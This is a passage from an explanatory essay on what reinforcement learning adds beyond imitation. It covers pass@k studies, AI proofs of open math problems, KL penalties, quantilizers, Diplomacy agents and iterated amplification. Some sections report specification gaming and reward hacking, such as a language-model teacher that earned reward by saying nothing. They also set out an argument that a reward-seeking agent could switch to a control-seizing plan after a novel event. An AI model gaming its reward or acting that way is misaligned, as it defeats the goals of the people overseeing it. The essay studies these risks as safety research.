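and researchers average this over the problems in a test. (In practice they make n attempts, count the successes, and work out what share of all possible selections of k attempts includes at least one.)

Suppose half the problems in a test are moderate and half are hard. The base model solves moderate problems on 10% of attempts and hard ones on 2%. After training, it solves moderate problems on 80% of attempts and never solves hard ones.

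| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has also halved the share of problems the model can solve at all. This can happen because the model earns so little reward on hard problems, where all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time. Training reinforces whatever works on the moderate problems, and the rarer approach that works on the hard ones can disappear.

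Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images, where the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained version's.

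Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition-style problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those. They conclude that the training methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them new ways of reasoning.

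Their evidence that training adds little at large k is stronger than their evidence that it lowers performance. They tried six training algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier test, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Three of the six were also slightly ahead on the 821 problems. The clear decline came with longer GRPO training, but even that run was short. It lasted 450 steps and, going by the settings they report, used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's. They left open whether much more training would eventually make a model better than its base.

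Yue and colleagues give a plausible reason why language should differ from Go. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, so a model needs pretraining to write anything that earns reward. Pretraining then keeps the model close to what it already knows, because text that strays far from this is usually nonsense. AlphaGo Zero could add random noise to its search and still get a legal move worth evaluating, whereas a random word in the middle of a proof will more often spoil it.

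Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger system's outputs, did widen what a model could solve. DeepSeek had trained a small Qwen model to copy R1's written solutions, and Yue and colleagues found that this model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So imitation added abilities where outcome training on a small model hadn't, although those abilities came from a teacher model that had itself learned largely from outcomes. Yue and colleagues didn't run the same test to see whether R1 could solve more than its own base model.

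### When many attempts give the wrong impression

Large values of k can make a base model look more capable than it is, because a model that makes enough guesses will get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random 1,024 times per problem would guess the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. On the GSM8K word problems, they took the questions that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 of them with correct reasoning in at least one solution. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with correct reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had a correctly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model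 for four of six. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the pattern held on the remaining 18. The results were much the same for programming, where guessing hardly matters because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Luck therefore doesn't explain the finding, though the hand checks of AIME cover very few problems.

### Longer training and new combinations

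The best-known reply, *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), argues that earlier studies stopped too soon, and that much longer training on a wider range of tasks does let a model solve problems its base model can't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead attributes the limit to the choice of problems. The model never solves the problems that most require a new way of reasoning, so they never produce a reward to learn from. A curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, is meant to overcome this, and the paper claims it can move the limit at large k.

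Other researchers have studied whether outcome training teaches models to combine skills they already have. A new combination would count as a new method for many purposes, even if each part is familiar. *OMEGA* (2025) reports mostly negative results. After training on two mathematical skills separately, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that needed both. On problems that needed an entirely different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

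Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer in the game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those they had trained on, and found expressions with structures that hadn't appeared in training. They learned balanced expressions like the one above before lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right, as in 50 − (3 × (7 + 2)). This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the 50 before it has worked out the rest.

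Training on combined problems seems to help a great deal. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first goes into the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the averages were 78% and 58%.

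*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that such examples can be essential. The researchers gave models chains of small calculations in a finite number system, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts led to large improvements in models that had already seen worked examples with two parts, but none in models that had learned only the separate calculations. The researchers note that this conflicts with a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had, and they don't fully explain the difference. Their result fits the way GRPO works, since a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward.

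On this evidence, outcome training can extend a kind of combination that a model already manages sometimes, but starting a new kind is harder. Most of these tasks are artificial, though, and the models are small by current standards.

The newest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), examines individual choices within a solution. It tests competing explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain from reinforcement learning to "a few decisions the base model would not make". The study covers only one trained model and its base.

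Even small changes in such decisions can have a large effect. Suppose a proof requires 50 correct decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the figure to 98% per decision, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time. On a pass@256 test, the problem would appear to be beyond the base model's reach, although the base model usually gets each decision right. On long tasks, better selection among steps the base model can already take can therefore produce results it would almost never reach.

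### Open problems in mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that no person had solved. They could not have copied complete solutions from the literature, but they may still have combined familiar methods.

The best controlled evidence comes from 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so lucky guesses did not count. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, while 172 attempts at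 56 of the other problems all failed.

One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The largest number doesn't have to be a power of two, since 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. It built these sets from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found this version more natural.

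Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving an open problem doesn't prove that a model had a significant new idea. Many solutions combine existing techniques, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to tell which has happened. On a first look, Astra's four proofs of one problem contained three distinct arguments, and its six disproofs of another also contained three, so it seems able to reach the same result in several ways.

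Progress after that was quick. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many of them came from one OpenAI release.

OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 results, OpenAI claimed that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). That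 would leave little room for human guidance, but Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in an article about ten earlier results from OpenAI. Leech and colleagues said that nobody had yet checked this for the October results.

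The most famous claims are at different stages of checking:

- In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.
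- In October, OpenAI claimed half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had convened, accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, and it had not come out.
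- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had obtained with AI. Two accounts of the same *Financial Times* article differ on its status. Vedomosti (2026) describes the proof as still under assessment, while 72news.ru (2026) adds, from another newspaper, that researchers had verified it.

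Mathematicians' comments suggest that these proofs build heavily on human methods. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity. He believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he's right, the AI's main advantage in this case was the amount of difficult work it could do. Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built.

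These results show that models which began by imitating human text can now go beyond what people have achieved on some problems, but not how much of that comes from outcome search. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. The companies may have rewarded correct answers, used human or AI judges of reasoning, added expert-written proofs, or combined all of these with a great deal of search while the model worked on each problem. Epoch AI's test fixes the budget and conditions of each attempt, but not the earlier training. A more informative experiment would give Astra's base model thousands of attempts at the Erdős problems that Astra has solved, using Lean to rule out lucky guesses, but this would require access to the base model.

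## Limiting how far an agent may move from human behaviour

Developers can mix imitation and outcome search in any proportion. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, which played better when training penalized it for departing from a model trained to imitate human players. A heavy enough penalty makes such an agent a pure imitator, while an agent with no penalty searches for whatever scores best. Between these extremes, the limit on the agent's performance depends on how much better an unusual move has to be before the agent will play it.

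### A price on unusual behaviour

Let Q(a) be the value of action a, h(a) the probability that a person takes it, and π(a) the probability that the agent does. The agent maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ h)

The first term is the value it can expect, and the second is a charge for differing from people. The number λ (lambda) sets the price, in the same units as value. To find the best policy, define

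p(a) = h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = λ log p(a) − λ log h(a) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the first formula cancels the terms in log h and leaves

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ p)

The agent's choices don't affect Z, and the divergence is at its minimum of zero when π equals p. So the best policy is p, the human probability times a factor that grows exponentially with value. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the formula also describes Bayesian updating, with the human probabilities as the starting beliefs and the exponential factor as the evidence.

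For the cyclist, whose three routes take 15, 18 and 12 minutes, the formula gives these results:

| λ, in minutes | Main road | Back streets | Canal path | Average minutes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copying) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 15.6 |
| 10 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 15.3 |
| 3 | 61% | 11% | 28% | 14.5 |
| 1 | 23% | under 1% | 77% | 12.7 |
| Near 0 (search) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12.0 |

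The staircase stays at zero in every row because she never rides down it, and multiplying zero by a bonus still gives zero. Even in the last row, the search covers only things she sometimes does, rather than everything a bicycle can do.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit in 2015. Her agent, called a quantilizer, ranks the actions a person might take by their estimated value. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the person's total probability, then picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as the person. If q is 100%, the agent acts just as the person would. As q approaches zero, it picks only the action with the highest estimated value among those the person might take.

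Discarding the other actions and rescaling multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Suppose c(a) is some harm, never negative, that the designers left out of their estimates. Then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ h(a) c(a)

An agent that picks from the top 1% therefore causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the human distribution, as *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, explains. If people trading shares would cause a market crash once in a million choices, the agent would cause one at most once in 10,000.

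The KL penalty has no such fixed limit. If the agent wrongly values the crash at 20λ above everything else, the exponential factor is about 485 million, and the agent will almost certainly cause the crash. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so the size of the overestimate for the top action doesn't matter.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The agent draws n actions from a model that imitates human behaviour and takes the one with the highest estimated value. An action can't be chosen unless it is in the sample, so the agent is at most n times as likely to take it as the model is. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case bound on harm as a quantilizer with q at 1%.

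### A move people play once in 10,000 times

Suppose a Go position has one move that people play once in 10,000 times, the figure Google gave for Move 37. That move wins 60% of games. Every other move wins 50%, including the standard reply, which people play half the time.

Humans are 5,000 times as likely to play the standard reply as the brilliant move. Under the KL penalty, the brilliant move's exponential bonus offsets this difference when its advantage is λ ln 5,000, or about 8.5λ, and the agent is then equally likely to play either move. The actual advantage is ten percentage points, so the agent prefers the brilliant move only if λ is below about 1.2 points.

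| Method | Chance of the brilliant move |
|---|---|
| Copying people | 0.01% |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 percentage points | 1.5% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 percentage point | 69% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1% |
| Best of 100 samples | 1% |
| Best of 10,000 samples | 63% |

Halving λ takes the agent from rarely choosing the move to usually choosing it, so developers who tune λ by trial and error could easily miss the point where its behaviour changes. The quantilizer is more predictable but gains very little here, since choosing from the top 1% raises the average chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. Ten thousand samples have about a 63% chance of including the move, and something still has to recognize it as the best.

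Best-of-n can also depart less from human behaviour than a common estimate suggests. This estimate puts its KL divergence from the copy at log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 10,000 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) warns that the true figure can be quite different. In the Go example it is only about 5.2 nats, because all the moves except one are equally good and choosing among them adds no divergence.

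None of these methods requires anyone to understand the agent's steps. A KL penalty or a quantilizer limits how much more often the agent takes a step than people do, whereas approval, as Farquhar and colleagues use it, limits the agent to steps whose usefulness an overseer can predict.

A modest limit on departures can still allow a large improvement over a long task, because small departures add up, provided that the good steps are already common. In the earlier example of a proof with 50 decisions, raising the model's accuracy on each decision from 80% to 98% requires a departure of about 0.15 nats per decision, or 7.6 nats for the whole proof. Getting the same success rate by sampling whole proofs from the base model would take more than 30,000 attempts.

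### Where quantilizers run into trouble

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as they would be for a person, so the guaranteed limit on expected harm becomes almost useless. Designers can avoid this by having the agent rank whole courses of action and pick once, but the agent then needs good estimates of each course's value.

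*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the measured reward. Quantilizers offer the best protection when the measured reward overrates bad actions. If it mainly underrates good ones, pure copying or pure optimization has a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving forward without falling. In all three tasks, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the poor reward but badly on the real aim, where the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizer trained on the top 1% of human runs also did much better than plain copying with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain copying on a pinball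 game and a driving task.

This result isn't encouraging, because the pinball game was the only one of the three that met the theory's conditions. The small amount of data may partly explain it. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, and the top 1% of those is about four games, which is very little to train a network on.

Choosing q is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from, and warns that a designer can keep adjusting q for better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues instead that quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning, good and bad, and so would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The Go example supports both concerns, since a cautious q gains almost nothing and the brilliant move becomes likely only at values of q that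 remove most of the protection.

### A little search can make a copy more human

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that moving away from the copy doesn't always make an agent less like people, although it has in the examples so far. They added a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, with 50 tries per move, to the Maia chess networks. They did the same with a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games.

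The constant c in the search formula plays the same role as λ. The larger c is, the closer the search stays to the moves the human-trained network predicts, and the less influence position evaluations have. (This kind of search implicitly measures the divergence in the other order, KL(h ‖ π), so the exponential formula doesn't apply exactly.) The table shows how often the top choice matched the human's move.

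| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search improved the predictions in every row, but too much made them worse. Search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings they won more than 90% of games against the network alone while still predicting people better than it did.

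The likely explanation is that good players look ahead, which a network that only predicts the next move can't fully reproduce. The network trained on players rated about 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them. Search restores some of this planning, which fits with the larger benefit for stronger players. Much of the improvement may therefore come from catching up with the people the network copied. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against human players, so the experiment can't show how far this method could surpass them.

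### Diplomacy, where other people are part of the task

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They give their orders simultaneously and can hardly win without one another's support. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves.

The program DORA learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. It became superhuman at a two-player version, but it plays the full game badly with anyone except copies of itself. Players can cooperate using many different conventions, and nothing in self-play steers a program toward the ones people use.

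Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty to search in this game to keep the agent close to human play. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the pure copy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and also predicted human orders better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then brought the penalty into self-play training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players vary in how closely they follow the human copy, and draws a different λ for them each time it plans. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who didn't know which player was the program.

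| Player | Rank by rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Best-rated human | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

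This is weaker evidence for keeping agents close to human behaviour than it may seem. After the first turn, Diplodocus uses a λ of only 0.0001 for its own orders. By the 8.5λ rule, an order that people give once in 10,000 times needs an advantage of less than a tenth of a percentage point to become as likely as one they give half the time. The penalty therefore barely restricts what the agent itself does. Diplodocus gets most of its benefit from modelling the other players' behaviour as human-like, which makes human conventions worth following. An agent doing science or engineering might gain much less, because nature doesn't follow human conventions.

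### Measuring distance from a copy instead of a person

Every method so far needs h, the human probabilities, but developers have only a model that predicts them. Cohen and colleagues argue that using this model breaks the safety guarantee of the KL penalty, because an agent can stay close to the model while doing things no person would do.

Suppose the cyclist never rides down staircases, but her copy, which can't be certain of this, gives them a probability of one in 10,000. By the usual measure, KL(h ‖ copy), the copy is almost perfect. An agent that behaves exactly like the copy has a divergence of zero from it and an infinite divergence from her. Now suppose the staircase is three minutes faster than the canal path, her fastest route, and λ is 0.3 minutes. The exponential factor then raises the staircase's probability about 22,000-fold relative to the canal path. In the copy, the canal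 path is only 1,000 times as likely as the staircase, so the agent will ride down the staircase on most mornings.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator. It considers every hypothesis about the person that a computer program can express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. One hypothesis is that she will go on acting as she has. Another is that she will do so until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well. The second needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and a way to search for the best plan, but it may not need much.

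If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the imitator still gives the second hypothesis at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. Anyone sampling from the imitator would never see it act on that hypothesis, so the result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation alone is probably safe. But an agent trained to seek reward can follow the second hypothesis deliberately. The switch incurs a one-time penalty of at most 693 nats, which is less than a thousandth of a nat per action over a million actions. More training data hardly helps, because there is always some fairly simple event that hasn't happened yet.

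To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned reward when an automatic rating showed that the student's replies sounded positive. They gave it a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. Another language model, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of pairs and to the 10-nat teacher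 in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make the model always do something it used to do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. That is a guess about the training data, though a reasonable one. They also found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget. Behaviour can therefore change completely while the average divergence per token stays low, and they recommend that developers watch the total divergence instead.

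The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and earns a good reward, but it is very different from a plan to seize control, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't confirm that the most rewarding policies are generally simple. A strict limit could also still work under the proof, since a total limit of 20 nats would rule out a switch that actually required 693. The danger is greater when developers apply a small penalty per token and let the total grow with the length of the task, or when a real network gives the bad behaviour a much higher probability than the proof guarantees.

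Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling built on the same copy also inherit its errors, but they multiply the probability of each error by at most a known factor. If the copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the staircase, best-of-100 sampling takes it at most 1% of the time, no matter how many minutes the staircase saves.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator itself to make it "pessimistic". It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives the cyclist a 60% chance of taking the main road, 30% the back streets and 10% the canal path, while another gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The imitator uses 50%, 30% and 10%, and in the remaining 10% of cases it asks her what to do. If either model gives the staircase zero probability, so does the imitator. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator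 never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any limit on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator also holds for its divergence from the person.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend doing so when mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying this close to people could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They describe the approach as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

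## Amplification: building more than human ability from human-sized steps

In most of the methods so far, the demonstrator or overseer works alone. If she could hand parts of a problem to AI assistants, she would do better work, and a model that copied her would learn to match that work without assistants. She could then use the new model as her assistant and repeat the process. Christiano writes in the Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning that when the demonstrators use AI systems, the copy's performance could "radically exceed human capabilities".

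If this works, developers can train an AI entirely by imitation and still have it exceed human ability, while each person does only a small job she understands.

### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the method iterated amplification. One of their examples is a city that has to choose between two designs for a public transport system. A model that copied human judgments about such designs would copy the mistakes too, and real results take about ten years to come in. Amplification goes like this:

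1. A planner receives the question and thinks of a smaller one that would help, such as which design costs less.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. She repeats this a fixed number of times, asking for example how useful each design is and what could go wrong.
3. She reads the answers and decides which design is better. This takes value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept.
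4. The developers train the model to give her final answer directly from the original question.
5. She uses the new model as her assistant and moves on to harder questions.

The first three steps are the amplification, and the fourth is the distillation. At first the model answers at random, so the planner ignores it, and the model learns to answer the questions she can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, she can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns to answer the harder ones too. The developers also train a second model to predict how she splits questions and combines answers, and this model then does most of that work for her.

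The copies don't have to cooperate efficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. But the gain has to be larger than what is lost in distillation. With a 10% gain per round and no loss, 25 rounds would multiply performance by almost 11. If each distillation lost 5%, they would multiply it by about three, and if each lost 10%, the model would slowly get worse.

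### HCH, the ideal tree

Christiano named the ideal version HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained on AXRP (2021) that a good answer to a question is roughly what a person would say with more time and resources. One way to make that precise is to let the person ask subquestions to copies of themselves, who can ask subquestions to further copies, and so on.

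Write H(q, M) for the answer a person gives to question q when she can consult a machine M. HCH is a machine that satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M)

for every question, so that it always answers as she would if she could consult it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes this as the fixed point of the amplification step, meaning the point at which another round changes nothing. Training would reach it only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time.

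If the first model perfectly copies the person working alone, and each later model perfectly copies her working with the previous model's help, then after n further rounds the model answers like a tree of people n levels deep. If each person asks two subquestions, 100 rounds correspond to a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ people on the bottom level. Nobody builds that tree, because each round of training splits questions only one level down.

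The equation can have more than one solution. If the person passes every question on unchanged, then H(q, M) equals M(q), and any set of answers satisfies the equation. An answer so persuasive that every reader repeats it would also satisfy it. The person can avoid this by asking only questions that are in some sense smaller than the one she received, and by answering the smallest ones herself.

### What the tree could solve in theory

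Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the question, n. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial such as n² or n³. The class EXP allows up to 2 raised to such a polynomial steps, a number that soon becomes enormous as n grows.

Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) proves that HCH can solve every problem in EXP, while plain imitation solves only those in P. The proof treats the person as an algorithm that can solve exactly the problems in P, and it assumes perfect training and a model as powerful as it needs to be. "Weak" means that people in the tree exchange ordinary text. If they can also pass each other pointers to texts of any length, they can solve any problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually.

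The proof splits a long computation into single steps. The computation runs on a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A person is asked what state the computer is in after step i and which symbol it is reading. She asks three questions about step i − 1: what the state and current symbol were, which symbol was to the left, and which was to the right. She then applies the computer's rule once and answers. Similar questions cover the rest of the tape, and at step 0 she already knows the answers. Even after 10¹⁸ steps, the step number has only 19 digits, so every question is short enough for her to read.

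This would not work as a plan for real people. A tree with ten levels of splitting would get through only ten steps of the computation, which anyone could do on paper in a few minutes. The class P is also a poor model of a person, because it includes sorting, and nobody can sort a trillion numbers by hand.

The proof also assumes that the person knows which program to run. It therefore shows that a tree can carry out a known procedure through short questions, but gives little evidence about whether it can find a new one. An ideal tree could make discoveries by trying every possibility, which is itself a known procedure, but a real tree wouldn't have time. Each person understands her own step, but nobody in the tree has to know what the computation is for.

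### Counting the work and the mistakes

In a more realistic tree, people split each question into three, ten times over. The bottom level has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small questions, or leaves. At 15 minutes each, they take about 14,800 hours, or over seven working years. If each person above the leaves also spends 15 minutes, splitting questions and combining answers adds nearly four more. If all the copies on a level work at the same time, the final answer still arrives in under three hours.

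Suppose each of the 59,049 leaf answers has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the final answer is right only if every leaf is. On average, about 59 leaves will be wrong. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999 to the power 59,049, or about 2 in 10²⁶.

Voting greatly reduces errors. If three copies answer each leaf independently and the majority answer is used, a leaf goes wrong only when at least two copies do, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. All 59,049 leaves are then right about 84% of the time, using three times as much computation.

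This depends on the copies making their mistakes independently, but copies of one model have the same weights and training. Suppose each copy's total error rate stays at 0.1%, but some of the errors are misunderstandings that all three share.

| Share of errors common to all three copies | Chance that every leaf is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| All | Practically zero |

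More votes don't correct a shared misunderstanding, for the same reason that a low temperature didn't help the chess networks avoid a blunder most players make. Rephrasing the question or asking a different model might help.

In some trees, a wrong sub-answer doesn't always make the final answer wrong. The person combining the sub-answers may notice that one makes no sense, or her conclusion may not depend on it. Let s be the share of sub-answer errors that carry over into her answer. With three subquestions per question, each level multiplies the expected number of errors by 3s and adds her own new errors. If s is below one third, the total stays bounded however deep the tree is. If s is 20% and everyone makes new errors 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 0.25% of the time. If every error carries over, the expected number roughly triples at each level.

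So the size of the tree matters less than the kind of question. One wrong term in a long sum makes the total wrong, but a review of a transport design can probably still be sound even if it includes a bad estimate of how often the buses will be late.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In one, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. Only the result of a single move can be looked up. The decomposition splits a 20-move question into two 10-move questions, with the second starting from the answer to the first. Five halvings are enough to reduce 63 moves to a single move that can be looked up.

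A hand-written algorithm replaced the person, and a second model learned to imitate it. The table shows how many times the training process queried the algorithm.

| Puzzle | Times consulted |
|---|---|
| Work out a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Follow an item through repeated moves | 7,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find which of several groups of connected points a point belongs to | 20,000 |
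| Find the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

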